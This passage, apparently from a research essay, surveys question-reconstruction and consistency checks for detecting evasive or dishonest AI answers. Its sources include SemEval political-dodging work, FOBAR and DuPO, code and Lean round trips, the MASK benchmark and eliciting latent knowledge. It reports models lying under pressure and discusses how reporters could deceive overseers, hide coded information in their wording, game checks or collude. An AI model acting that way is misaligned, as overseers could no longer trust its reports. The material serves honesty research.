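Researchers could test such a check on political interviews, which contain many dodges. Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) ran a competition on detecting these dodges, described in *SemEval-2026 Task 6*. They cite earlier research in which politicians gave explicit replies to 39 to 46 percent of questions in televised interviews, compared with 70 to 89 percent for other people.

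The data come from 287 interviews with four US presidents between 2006 and 2023. ChatGPT split the conversations into about 3,400 pairs of questions and answers, and human annotators checked and labelled the pairs. The three broad labels are clear reply, clear non-reply and ambivalent, and nine narrower labels describe how the speaker replied. According to *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), 59 percent of the training examples are ambivalent, 31 percent are clear replies and 10 percent are clear non-replies.

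Even people find the narrow labels difficult. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports annotator agreement of 0.64 on the broad labels and 0.48 on the narrow ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. To allow for this, the competition accepted a prediction if it matched any annotator's label. The winning system reached an average F1 of 0.89 on the broad labels and 0.68 on the narrow ones.

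The leading systems prompted large language models to classify each answer alongside its question. None of those that Thomas and colleagues describe inferred the question from the answer, so the competition does not show how well reconstruction would work. Reconstruction would probably work best on dodging, in which the speaker ignores the question. Deflection should be harder to catch, because its on-topic beginning may be enough to recover the question.

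A study of the Canadian parliament comes closer to testing this. In *Measuring the Quality of Answers in Political Q&As with Large Language Models*, Alvarez and Morrier (2025) score an answer by how easily a trained model, given the question, can pick it out of a random set of answers. An earlier version, *Evaluating the Quality of Answers in Political Q&A Sessions* (Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), instead defines quality as how accurately the question can be inferred from the answer. Neither measure requires human labels.

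Alvarez and Morrier found that some answers had only a weak connection to the question, which suggests evasion, but that most were at least moderately relevant and far more so than random replies. But random replies are an easy comparison. If a minister were asked about hospital waiting times and talked about the number of nurses, the answer would still seem more relevant than one about fishing quotas or passports. The score is therefore more useful as a measure of relevance than as proof that a minister answered.

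### Four replies to the same question

Suppose a customer asks, "When does the Mill Street pharmacy open and close on Saturdays?" The table shows which kinds of evasion two methods would catch: ordinary reconstruction by wording and the Ragas answer relevancy score, which becomes zero if the model marks a reply as noncommittal. These results are inferred from the methods' rules, not measured.

| Reply | Question that a reconstructor would probably infer | Reconstruction score | Ragas score |
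|---|---|---|---|
| "Opening hours can vary, so it's best to check before you visit." | How can I make sure a shop is open? | Low | Zero |
| "The Mill Street pharmacy opens at eight and closes at seven on weekdays." | When does the Mill Street pharmacy open and close on weekdays? | High | High |
| "When does the Mill Street pharmacy open and close on Saturdays? That's a question many of our customers ask." | The customer's question | Very high | Zero if marked as noncommittal, otherwise very high |
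| "I don't know." | Almost anything | Low | Zero |

The reply about varying hours is easy to catch. It would fit questions about thousands of shops, so it is little help in working out which one the customer meant. Li and colleagues used mutual information to rank generic replies lower in dialogue for the same reason.

The reply about weekdays gets an F1 score of about 0.9, because the two questions differ by one word. A correct answer could easily score lower. In the original pharmacy example, the F1 score was only 0.36 because the reconstructor rephrased the question. The reconstructor identified the dodge correctly, so the fault is in the comparison. One remedy is to have the reconstructor choose between similar questions about Saturdays, Sundays and weekdays. The volunteers who read the speech about health care did well at a similar task, although their four topics were much further apart.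 Computing p(q|a) should also help, because a reply about weekdays makes a question about Saturdays unlikely, even when the two questions are worded similarly.

The reply that repeats the question passes because reconstruction tests whether the question can be recovered, and the reconstructor can copy it from the reply. A developer could delete any restatement of the question before running the check. That would leave "That's a question many of our customers ask", from which nobody could recover the subject. But deleting every word that the question and answer share would remove too much. It would reduce a good answer to "opens at nine, closes at one", and the reconstructor could no longer tell which pharmacy or which day it concerned.

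Another remedy is to have a model read the reply and extract Saturday's opening and closing times. It would find neither in any of these four replies. This tests directly whether the customer received the information, though it no longer involves reconstructing the question from the answer. It would also catch a reply that gives only the opening time.

### Honest ignorance and refusals

As in the city example, "I don't know" gets a low score because it fits any question. A longer version, "I don't know when the Mill Street pharmacy opens and closes on Saturdays", gets a very high score. Both answers are equally honest and neither gives the customer any information, so the difference in score comes entirely from the wording.

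A false answer can also score higher than an honest one. If a developer chose replies by reconstruction score, a full sentence with an invented closing time would beat "I don't know". The Ragas rule has the same effect because it gives zero to an admission of ignorance but not to a confident error.

*ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reproduces a labeling scheme for political interviews that counts an admission of ignorance as a clear non-reply, but dodging and deflection as ambivalent. An overseer could do better by first setting aside clear non-replies in the same way, then computing a reconstruction score only for replies that purport to answer the question.

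The winning system in the competition worked in a similar order. According to Thomas and colleagues, it first looked for claims of ignorance, refusals and requests for clarification, then classified the remaining answers in more detail. The separation will not be perfect. Agreement between annotators was 0.97 when they distinguished clear replies from clear non-replies, but fell to 0.65 when they distinguished clear non-replies from ambivalent answers.

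Separating these replies also does not show whether they are honest. A president who says "I don't know" may know the answer, and so may a model. Thomas and colleagues warn that their labels describe how clearly someone responds, not whether the person is truthful. If an overseer excused every claim of ignorance, a model could avoid the check by claiming ignorance every time. The overseer would need to record how often the model claims ignorance and compare that with what it can answer under other conditions.

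Refusals cause a related problem. Wang and colleagues excluded unsafe requests from their tests, but they suggest that the score could be reversed for such requests, so that being able to recover the request easily would be a sign that the model had complied. However, a polite refusal often names what it refuses. The request is easy to recover from "I can't explain how to break into a neighbour's house", so the reversed score would treat that refusal as compliance.

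The safety filter of Yerram and colleagues could also fail on that sentence by inferring a request for help with burglary and blocking the reply. The mistake does little harm here, because the system refuses unsafe requests and the model had already refused this one.

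## Does it work better where the answer can be computed backwards?

Reconstruction works better when the reconstructor is given most of the question and has to calculate the missing part. A bare answer such as "42" fits many problems, and FLIP was barely better than chance on maths even with full responses. A reconstructor that is given the proposed answer and the problem with one number missing can often work out that number exactly.

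### Solving for a missing number

In *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) have a model solve a problem several times to produce candidate answers. For each candidate, they replace a number in the problem with X, add the candidate as a known fact, and ask the model to find X. They repeat this for every number in the problem and choose the candidate with which the model most often recovers the original numbers.

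*Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar method called FOBAR. One of its problems asks for the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers whose sum is 69. The model gave the correct answer, 21, in 16 of 40 attempts and the middle number, 23, in the other 24, so a majority vote would choose the wrong answer.

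To check the candidates, FOBAR replaces 69 with x and asks the model to find x from each candidate, ten times each. Starting from the right answer, 21, the model got 69 every time (21 + 23 + 25), which matches the original problem. Starting from the wrong answer, 23, it got 75 every time (23 + 25 + 27). FOBAR then multiplies each candidate's share of the forward votes by its share of the backward successes and takes the square root, which gives about 0.63 for 21 and almost zero for 23.

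A wrong answer can lead back to the masked number only if the backward calculation also goes wrong. Suppose the correct answer is a = f(x, k), where x is the masked number and k is the rest of the problem. Given a wrong answer b, a reconstructor that makes no mistakes looks for values z such that f(z, k) = b. The original x can't be one of them, because f(x, k) equals a.

The benefit depends on the model and the baseline. Weng and colleagues found that the check raised a 2022 OpenAI model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 60.8 to 65.1 percent. When they already used a majority vote over many attempts, the check raised accuracy only from 78.0 to 78.3 percent. Without the vote, a weaker model improved only from 13.8 to 13.9 percent, probably because it was too poor at arithmetic to check its own answers.

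Jiang and colleagues report that FOBAR beat majority voting overall on six sets of problems with three models, including GPT-4. Majority voting left room for improvement, since at least one attempt had the right answer in about 60 percent of the problems that the vote got wrong.

### Right answers that fail and wrong ones that pass

The check fails if the masked number has no effect on the answer. In an example from Weng and colleagues, Dana works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday, at $13 an hour, and the problem asks what she earned at the weekend. The answer is $169, for 13 hours at $13. If we mask the 9, the reconstructor cannot recover it, because any number of Friday hours is consistent with $169. Weng and colleagues mask every number in turn because one chosen at random might be irrelevant.

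A number in the question can also matter without being recoverable from the answer. Suppose a farmer has 69 eggs and wants to know how many boxes of 12 she can fill. The answer is 5, but it would be the same for any number of eggs from 60 to 71. A reconstructor might reasonably return 60, and the check would then reject the right answer.

These two problems cause false alarms, but a misreading can make a wrong answer pass. Suppose a model counts Friday as part of the weekend, so it multiplies 22 hours by $13 and answers $286. Working backwards with the same misreading, it divides 286 by 13 to get 22, subtracts the 10 and 3 hours from the other two days, and recovers the 9 hours on Friday. The right answer, $169, would fail because it would give 0 hours on Friday. More attempts would not help if the model misread the problem every time, but a different model might help if it read the problem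 correctly.

Jiang and colleagues contrast their method, FOBAR, with RCoT, an earlier method that reconstructs the text of the question and then looks for factual inconsistencies. They argue that RCoT's more complicated comparison can itself introduce errors, whereas FOBAR only checks whether two numbers are the same.

They also suggest extending FOBAR to other tasks by masking an informative word. For example, joining the last letters of "Whitney Erika Tj Benito" gives "yajo". The method hides "Erika" and asks the model to choose between "Erika" and "Dqhjz", given the proposed answer. "Erika" fits if the answer's second letter is "a". However, a model might choose "Erika" because it is a name, whatever the proposed answer. Another name with a different last letter, such as "Ellen", would be a better option than "Dqhjz".

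### Training on the missing part

*DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method of the same name that uses this kind of check as a reward. The method divides the input into a known part and an unknown part, then uses the known part and the model's output to recover the unknown part. The reward depends on how close the recovered part is to the original. For the sum A + B = C, the model might be given A and its own answer C, and recover B as C − A. In mathematics the reward is all or nothing, because the recovered number either matches or doesn't.

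A program prepares the problems by replacing numbers with variables, skipping numbers that are unlikely to be useful, such as subscripts and the limits in inequalities. Two filters then check a set of sampled answers to each problem. The first requires at least one sampled answer to lead back to the hidden number, which removes most problems in which that number has no effect or can't be recovered. The second removes problems in which two or more different answers lead back to it.

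Neither filter uses the correct answer, so a consistent misreading can pass both. In Dana's problem, $286 might be the only sampled answer that leads back to 9 hours, and DuPO would then reward it even though it is wrong.

Even so, the method improved every model in the main tests. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems (AMC23, AIME24, AIME25 and HMMT).

| Model | Before training | After training |
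|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 30.2% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.9% | 74.4% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 77.1% | 84.4% |

The benchmarks score the final answers against the correct ones, so these gains are not just higher reconstruction scores. She et al. also trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no earlier instruction training, either with DuPO or with rewards based on the known correct answers. After 600 steps, both versions reached about 35 percent. On these problems, rewarding the model for recovering a hidden number evidently worked almost as well as rewarding it for matching the known answer.

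The choice of what to hide mattered. On three of the benchmarks, training raised Qwen3-4B from 77.2 to 84.7 percent with the filters, but only to 79.3 percent without them. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, leaving out the filters removed about half of the gain.

DuPO can also choose between answers without any training. On the two AIME contests, selecting the answer with the best backward accuracy raised Qwen3-4B's score from 68.4 to 77.7 percent. The published comparison omits a majority vote over the same answers. Such a vote alone might have produced some of the improvement, as it did for Weng and colleagues.

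In one harder geometry problem, a triangle has a circumscribed circle of radius 13 and an inscribed circle of radius 6, and a further condition makes the product of two of its sides six times the product of the radii, or 468. Two wrong answers, 108 and 312, never led back to either radius. For example, 312 implies an inscribed circle of radius 4 instead of 6. The right answer, 468, succeeded in 69.1 percent of attempts, so the model made many mistakes when working backwards. A threshold requiring every attempt to succeed would have rejected 468.

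Shuaijie She and colleagues also trained a translation model with DuPO, but in translation the reconstructor has to recover the whole source sentence, and BLEU measures how closely the reconstruction matches it. They expect open-ended tasks such as creative writing to be harder. For these, they suggest hiding a requirement, such as the theme or tone, and having the reconstructor recover it, but they have not tested this.

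### Describing code and writing it again

The comparison can also be made stricter for programs, because a computer can run both the original and the reconstruction. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) have a model describe a piece of code in ordinary language. They then replace the code with the description, written as a comment, and have the same model write the missing part. The round trip succeeds if the new code passes the program's existing tests, even if its wording and structure differ from the original.

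The rest of the program stays visible, which makes the task easier, but the model may guess the missing code from its surroundings regardless of the description. Allamanis and colleagues therefore repeat the test with an empty instruction, "TODO: Implement.", and subtract that score from the original. They call the difference the forward lift. The table shows some of their results on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The third column is calculated from the published scores and lifts.

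| Model | Round trip succeeds | Succeeds without a description | Forward lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 8.3% | 8.5% | −0.2 points |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 18.9% | 15.2% | 3.7 points |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 34.8% | 15.2% | 19.6 points |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 40.2% | 9.8% | 30.4 points |

Gemini Nano 2 had more than twice the round-trip score of PaLM 2-S, but most of its successes did not depend on the description. Subtracting such successes could also be useful when checking ordinary answers. An overseer could measure how well a reconstructor recovers the question from an empty or generic answer, and give credit only for improvement over that baseline.

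Across seven models, the round-trip score correlated at 0.96 with the usual measure of programming ability, in which a model writes code from a human description. The correlation was also 0.96 on a set of data-science problems. The models are old, and, as in translation, the correlations concern average ability rather than single outputs.

A model could cheat by repeating the code instead of describing it. Allamanis and colleagues limit descriptions to 128 characters. They think ordinarily trained models are unlikely to cheat this way, but warn that the behavior could arise naturally if developers trained a model to increase the score.

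Passing the tests also does not prove that two programs always behave the same way, since the tests may miss some cases. And if the original code contains a bug, an accurate description may lead the model to reproduce it. The round trip then succeeds even though the code does not do what the programmer wanted, because it only checks the description against the code.

### Translating formal mathematics back into words

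Checking a program's purpose has a close counterpart in mathematics. Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, verify proofs written in a formal language. Before Lean can check a theorem from a textbook, somebody has to translate it into that language, a step called formalisation. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that this statement means the same as the textbook's.

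Formal statements that Lean accepts as well-formed are often unfaithful to the original. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on GPT-5.2 formalised 227 university-level statements. Lean accepted 87.2 percent of the results, but two language models judged only 57.7 percent faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference was due to real errors.

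One remedy is to translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language and compare it with the original. *FMC* (2025) uses this to filter formalised competition problems, on the grounds that language models are better at translating out of Lean than into it. *AIProver* (2026) explains that a formal statement has to spell out every condition, so the back-translator only has to express what is already there. A translator into Lean has to supply details that mathematicians leave unstated, and can guess wrong.

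In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) applied the check to three large collections of formalised mathematics. The back-translator was given only the Lean statement. A model from a different family then judged whether the back-translation and the textbook version each implied the other, which is a stricter test than measuring how similar their wording is.

For comparison, another model judged the Lean statements directly against the textbook. It found, for example, that a theorem about matrices of any size had been proved in Lean only for sizes 1 to 7, and that some theorems had gained extra conditions. Two human experts agreed with 18 of 20 of this model's verdicts, but they did not check the round-trip verdicts in the same way.

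The two methods flagged similar shares of each collection, but often different statements. In the collection from a system called RepoProver, direct judging flagged 18 percent and the round trip 19 percent. They agreed on 78.4 percent of the statements, modestly more than the about 70 percent expected if each had flagged statements at random at those rates. For the other two collections, they agreed on 73 and 75 percent, compared with about 52 and 62 percent by chance. The similar totals are therefore weak evidence that either method identifies the right statements.

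Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared a round-trip check with human judgment on competition problems. They let two translation models try each problem up to 128 times. The check back-translates each attempt and has a language model compare the result with the original problem. For the Herald translator, the check passed 97.5 percent of the problems, but humans accepted 62.7 percent. For the Kimina translator, the figures were 98.4 and 90.6 percent.

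With only one attempt per problem, the check was stricter than humans. It passed 49.6 percent for Herald and 58.6 percent for Kimina, while humans accepted 55.3 and 88.1 percent. Repeated attempts probably explain much of why it was more lenient than humans in other settings. If a check wrongly passes 5 percent of bad translations and its errors are independent, it has over a 99 percent chance of passing at least one of 128 bad translations.

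### How a translator hides an error

A back-translator may also write what the statement was probably intended to mean instead of what it actually means. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical problems written in Lean, lists errors caused by Lean's conventions. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0.

Suppose a textbook says that subtracting a number and then adding it back leaves the original number unchanged. A careless formalisation might be (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers a and b. In Lean this is false because subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so (3 − 5) + 5 is 5, not 3. But a back-translator that reads the minus sign in the ordinary way will reproduce the textbook's sentence, so comparing the two sentences won't reveal the error.

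Models do repair faulty proofs when translating them into Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, a 2026 paper on AI formalisation, a user gave ChatGPT-6 an incorrect proof of a true statement and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a correct proof instead. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the result might conclude that the original proof was sound.

*ITPEval* (2026) provides indirect evidence that models also repair errors during a round trip. Five models formalised statements, described the code in ordinary language, and formalised the descriptions again. In Lean, 53 of 491 first attempts passed verification, as did 56 of 493 second attempts, but only 36 passed both times. So 20 second versions passed although the first had failed, which means that a working second version does not show that the first one worked. Some of the first failures may have been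 syntax errors, which a description leaves out.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) follow the same three steps in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, but make the last comparison exact. They tested 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law, comparing the first formalisation of each rule with the second using a solver, a program that can decide whether two logical formulas are equivalent. Before any repairs, the two formalisations were equivalent for between 45 and 67 percent of the rules, depending on the model and the type of rule.

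The exact comparison leaves out the original text, so it can miss errors in the first formalisation. If that formalisation drops a condition, its description will lack the condition too, and so will the second formalisation. The two formulas will then match, and the solver will report success. Amrollahi and colleagues describe this limitation and call agreement necessary but not sufficient. Agreement is not strictly necessary, though, because a faithful first formalisation can fail the check if a later step goes wrong.

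The human evaluation contains such false alarms. One of the researchers, an expert, judged 13 of the 14 formalisations that passed the check to be faithful, but also 8 of the 11 that failed it. The rest had only minor errors. A separate language model compared the original rules with the descriptions and found a contradiction or an unrelated meaning in about 16 percent of the pairs that passed and 29 percent of those that failed. Passing is therefore useful evidence of faithfulness, although the percentages come from a model that often misjudges legal wording.

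For statements about what a program should do, *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) instead checks whether each clause of the original appears in the formal version and vice versa, with the relevant code as context. Because the comparison includes the original text, it may catch a dropped condition.

### Hiding part of the question

The checks in the table differ mainly in how much the reconstructor has to guess and how closely its result must match the original.

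| Check | What is hidden | What the reconstructor sees | How the result is compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing number | One number | The rest of the problem and the final answer | The numbers must be equal |
| Code round trip | A piece of code | The surrounding program and a description | The new code must pass the tests |
| Legal rules | The first formalisation | A description of it and a fixed logical vocabulary | A solver tests equivalence |
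| Back-translated Lean | The textbook statement | The Lean statement | A model judges the meaning |
| Open question | The whole question | The answer | Wording, vectors or p(q\|a) |

The most successful cases hide something specific, limit what could fill the gap, and have a definite test for success. An open question has none of these advantages.

The reconstructor must also be unable to copy the hidden part of the question. FOBAR and DuPO give it only the final answer, because a full solution to the problem about odd numbers would probably mention 69. The limit on code descriptions serves a similar purpose, as does masking names in a search agent's queries. But because the mathematical check uses only the final answer, it doesn't test the reasoning, and a solution that reaches 21 through two mistakes that cancel out still passes.

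Hiding part of a factual question does not give the same protection. Suppose we remove the day from the question about the Mill Street pharmacy and give the reconstructor the answer "nine to six". It can rule out Saturday if it has the pharmacy's timetable, but otherwise it can only guess which day sounds most likely. The problem about odd numbers contains the rule that connects 69 to 21, but the pharmacy question contains no rule that connects Saturday to one o'clock. The overseer would therefore need the timetable, and could then check the answer directly.

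## Can it tell a lie from an honest answer?

A reconstruction score generally can't separate a lie from an honest mistake, because it doesn't depend on what the speaker believes. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Whether a statement is honest depends on whether the speaker believes it.
2. The score depends only on the question, the statement and the reconstructor.
3. Two speakers can answer a question in the same words even if only one of them believes those words.

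The two answers then get the same score, although one is honest and the other is a lie.

The first premise follows from defining honesty as saying what one believes. A wider definition also counts evasion as dishonest, but whether a direct answer is a lie still depends on what the speaker believes. The third premise is easy to satisfy. For example, one assistant has an old notice and says that the Mill Street pharmacy closes at six on Saturdays. Another has the current notice, which gives one o'clock, but it was told to bring in afternoon customers, so it also says six.

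The second premise may not hold when the answering model is also the reconstructor, because the score can then depend on that model's beliefs. In the city example, the false answer "Sydney" scored higher with a reconstructor that believed Sydney was the capital. So if each model reconstructed the question from its own answer, a model that honestly believed this would score higher than one that knew better and lied. The difference disappears if the answer leaks the question, as both pharmacy answers do by naming the shop and the day.

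### Are liars less consistent?

If liars contradict themselves more often than honest speakers, a consistency check should catch some of them. InterrogateLLM takes its name from the questioning of suspects. According to *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, a review of research on people, both the public and professionals assume that inconsistency is a sign of deceit.

*Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* cites a meta-analysis in which people who judged speakers by their behaviour distinguished truths from lies 54 percent of the time, only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The paper argues for interviews that bring out contradictions between a person's separate accounts.

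A second interview is not enough by itself, however. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* reports that earlier studies found liars as consistent as truth tellers, presumably because liars try to repeat their first story. To make repeating it harder, the study gave participants no warning of the second interview and left a longer gap before it. Interviewers also asked focused questions, some about minor details, and told participants to answer without delay. Under these conditions, liars were less consistent and more evasive than truth tellers. The difference in evasiveness was larger for minor details than for central ones, but contradictions about minor details were no better at exposing liars than contradictions about central ones.

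Honest people also give inconsistent accounts. *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, a study of eyewitnesses, notes that accuracy and consistency are not strongly related. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people recalled an event twice. Details they gave both times were 95 percent accurate, compared with 93 percent for details they left out the second time and 87 percent for those they added. Contradictory details were much less accurate, at 49 percent.

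These findings may not carry over to language models. A person has to remember a lie and invent supporting details quickly, but a model with the earlier conversation in its prompt can read its previous answer. Without that conversation, it may still tell the same lie if the prompt contains the same instruction. An honest model may also vary its answers because its outputs are sampled at random.

Question reconstruction is also a poor substitute for a second interview, because it compares one statement with the question and involves no new questions for the speaker. To apply the interview research, an overseer would have to ask the assistant something unexpected, such as whether a customer could collect a prescription at three.

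### Comparing a model's statements with its beliefs

The MASK benchmark measures lying by questioning the same model with and without pressure. Ren and colleagues wrote about 1,500 examples, each built around a fact that a model probably knows. One concerns whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent (it was 11.4 percent). A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. Separately, they use neutral prompts to question the model about the same fact three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two questions about related details.

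Another model extracts the position taken in each response, and a program compares these positions. The tested model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts the belief it consistently expressed without pressure. The benchmark scores the accuracy of those beliefs separately.

The models of early 2025 often lied on this test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 percent of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Grok 2 in 63.0 percent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

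Ren and colleagues checked the labels in two ways. Human labels for 150 examples agreed with the automatic ones 86.4 percent of the time. They also gave GPT-4o a follow-up prompt that removed the pressure and asked whether its previous answer was true. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6 percent of the cases labeled clearly honest or clearly lying.

The lie rates come from prompts that pressure models to lie, so they don't describe ordinary conversations. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, which include requests to write disinformation and to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. According to Scale Labs, which helped build the benchmark, people wrote the prompts adversarially against a list of 2024 models. In most categories, 15 to 25 percent of the prompts ask for the falsehood directly,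 but in the disinformation category about half do. Some of the measured lies therefore come from models following an instruction to write something false.

Later work has used the benchmark to test ways of making models more honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests three methods that adjust a model's internal state while it writes. The best one raised the share of honest answers by Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6 to 81.2 percent. The gains were smaller on kinds of prompts not used to develop the methods, such as requests for statistics. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment with the same design, in which larger and more capable models were not reliably more honest.

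A high honesty score on the benchmark may not predict behaviour elsewhere. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran the benchmark on 12 models that also played impostors in a game of deception. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty but won about as often as the average impostor, and the study found no significant relationship between honesty scores and win rates. With only 12 models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

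The method also treats what a model says without pressure as what it believes, so it would count a model as honest if the model told the same lie in response to neutral questions.

### When the overseer can't check the answer

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider how to train a model to report what it knows about things that people can't verify. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what will happen and what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

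People can train the reporter on situations they understand, but two different reporters would give the same answers in those situations. The direct translator answers from the information in the predictor. The human simulator gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video. If a thief steals the diamond and makes the camera show it still in place, the direct translator says the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says it is still there.

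Rewarding answers that carry information about the video would not favour the direct translator, because the human simulator bases its answers on that video and may describe it very well. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest for solutions to this problem, argues that a person trying to predict the video would find the human simulator's answers more useful than the direct translator's, because they assume that the world works as the person expects.

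The direct translator's answers distinguish a safe diamond from a stolen one even when the video is identical, so they contain information about the predictor's internal state that the human simulator's answers lack. Some contest entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with that state. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video. Its answers depend on the state as much as honest answers would, but they can be false.

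A more promising group of proposals rewards a reporter for being useful to another AI. In the most common version, a second model is used to predict the predictor's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state, from the reporter's answers. This is a reconstruction check that targets an internal state instead of a question. A second model with limited computing power would have difficulty recovering the state from randomly chosen stories, but could probably use a straightforward account.

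The reporter could still hide information in its wording. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "On the pedestal is the diamond" mean the same thing, but the reporter could choose between them to pass the second model information about the activations. The reporter could also give arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check and use those answers as a code.

Entrants suggested removing differences in wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. The Alignment Research Center replied that some details could still vary freely. As an extreme example, a reporter could describe what is happening on the dark side of the moon in many ways without contradicting its other answers. Excluding irrelevant questions would fix that example. But if tampering is possible, the video doesn't settle whether it happened, so the reporter could use even its answer about tampering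 as part of the code. The center considers this assumption substantially more pessimistic than assuming simple codes in the wording, and it awarded prizes to proposals that only this objection defeated.

Consistency checks across situations have a similar weakness. Suppose two attempts to tamper with the camera are nearly identical, but a person could notice only one of them. A reporter that mentions only the noticeable attempt looks suspicious. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising this inconsistency, but they point out that a reporter could learn which inconsistencies people look for and adjust its answers to avoid them. They consider this objection far from conclusive, because finding such answers might take more computation than reporting the truth.

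Friedl and colleagues have since proved that no training strategy based on feedback that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that learns to predict the evaluation can behave just like an honest one during training, then give different answers about things the evaluators can't observe. A reward based on question reconstruction depends only on behaviour, so it can't guarantee honesty either. It could still produce an honest agent, but the theorem doesn't establish how likely that is.

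### Predicting another speaker's answer

Peer prediction rewards people for reports that help predict what others report, without checking the reports against the truth. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) gives the example of hospitals that label medical images when nobody knows the correct diagnosis. Each hospital's payment depends on the mutual information between its labels and another hospital's.

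*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong, 2016) explains why this can reward honesty. Distorting a report can't add information about what somebody else saw, so with many questions, truth-telling is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other strategy earns a higher reward on average, whatever the others do.

Suppose each hospital sees half of the images as benign and half as malignant, and the two hospitals see the same thing 90 percent of the time. The second hospital reports honestly. The table shows the mutual information per image for four ways the first hospital could report.

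| First hospital's reports | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| What it sees | 0.53 bits |
| The opposite for a random fifth of images | 0.17 bits |
| "Benign" every time | 0 bits |
| The opposite every time | 0.53 bits |

The last row shows the limit of the guarantee. Consistently swapping the labels leaves the mutual information unchanged, as it did with the false city names. *Water from Two Rocks* (2018) therefore describes mechanisms that pay truth-telling strictly more than any other equilibrium, except those that permute the labels in this way. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. An overseer needs other evidence, such as a few images with known diagnoses, to work out what each label means.

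The guarantee also depends on what the hospitals have in common. If both use the same faulty scanner, their honest reports will match but be wrong. If they secretly agree to label images by the patient's age, their reports may predict each other better than honest diagnoses would.

Unlike a reconstructed question, another speaker's answer can contain independent evidence about the facts. Suppose a second assistant has checked the pharmacy's hours and says one o'clock. A model might give that answer a probability of 0.2 at first, 0.7 after reading "one" from the first assistant, or 0.1 after reading "six". The honest answer then scores log₂(0.7/0.2), or about 1.8 bits, and the lie scores −1 bit. Reconstructing the question would give both answers about the same score.

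### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this idea to language models. Several participants answer a question, and a separate model, the expert, estimates how probable each answer is before and after reading another participant's answer. A participant's score is

sum over t and j of [log pⱼ(aₜ|aₛ) − log pⱼ(aₜ)]

where aₛ is the participant's own answer, aₜ is another participant's answer, and pⱼ is the probability given by expert j.

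Qiu and colleagues state that honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff. This requires all the participants and experts to start with the same beliefs about how likely each answer is. Since different models won't have identical beliefs, Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for large groups of participants and experts whose beliefs come from the same distribution.

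In the training experiment, Llama-3.1-8B became less accurate after training on 50,000 deceptive answers. Then training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using 120,000 pairs of answers, recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on direct judgments by a 7-billion-parameter model recovered less.

Another test used copies of one model, prompted to answer either honestly or deceptively. Direct judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it predicted honesty better as the gap widened. This was a surprise, but the expert only has to notice how one answer bears on another, which it can do without knowing the right answer.

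The experiments don't show that peer prediction can separate lies from honest mistakes. The deceptive models were told to mislead, so their lies were usually also wrong answers. Larger Llama models scored higher than smaller ones, which suggests that knowledge also raises the score. A less capable model could therefore score badly even if it honestly reported what it believed.

Qiu and colleagues prove their theorems for a participant that lies alone, and they leave collusion to further research. Language models might lie in the same way without communicating, because similar training could give them the same misconceptions or tendency to mislead. Adding copies of one model would then make a false answer look better supported.

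### Making an omission visible

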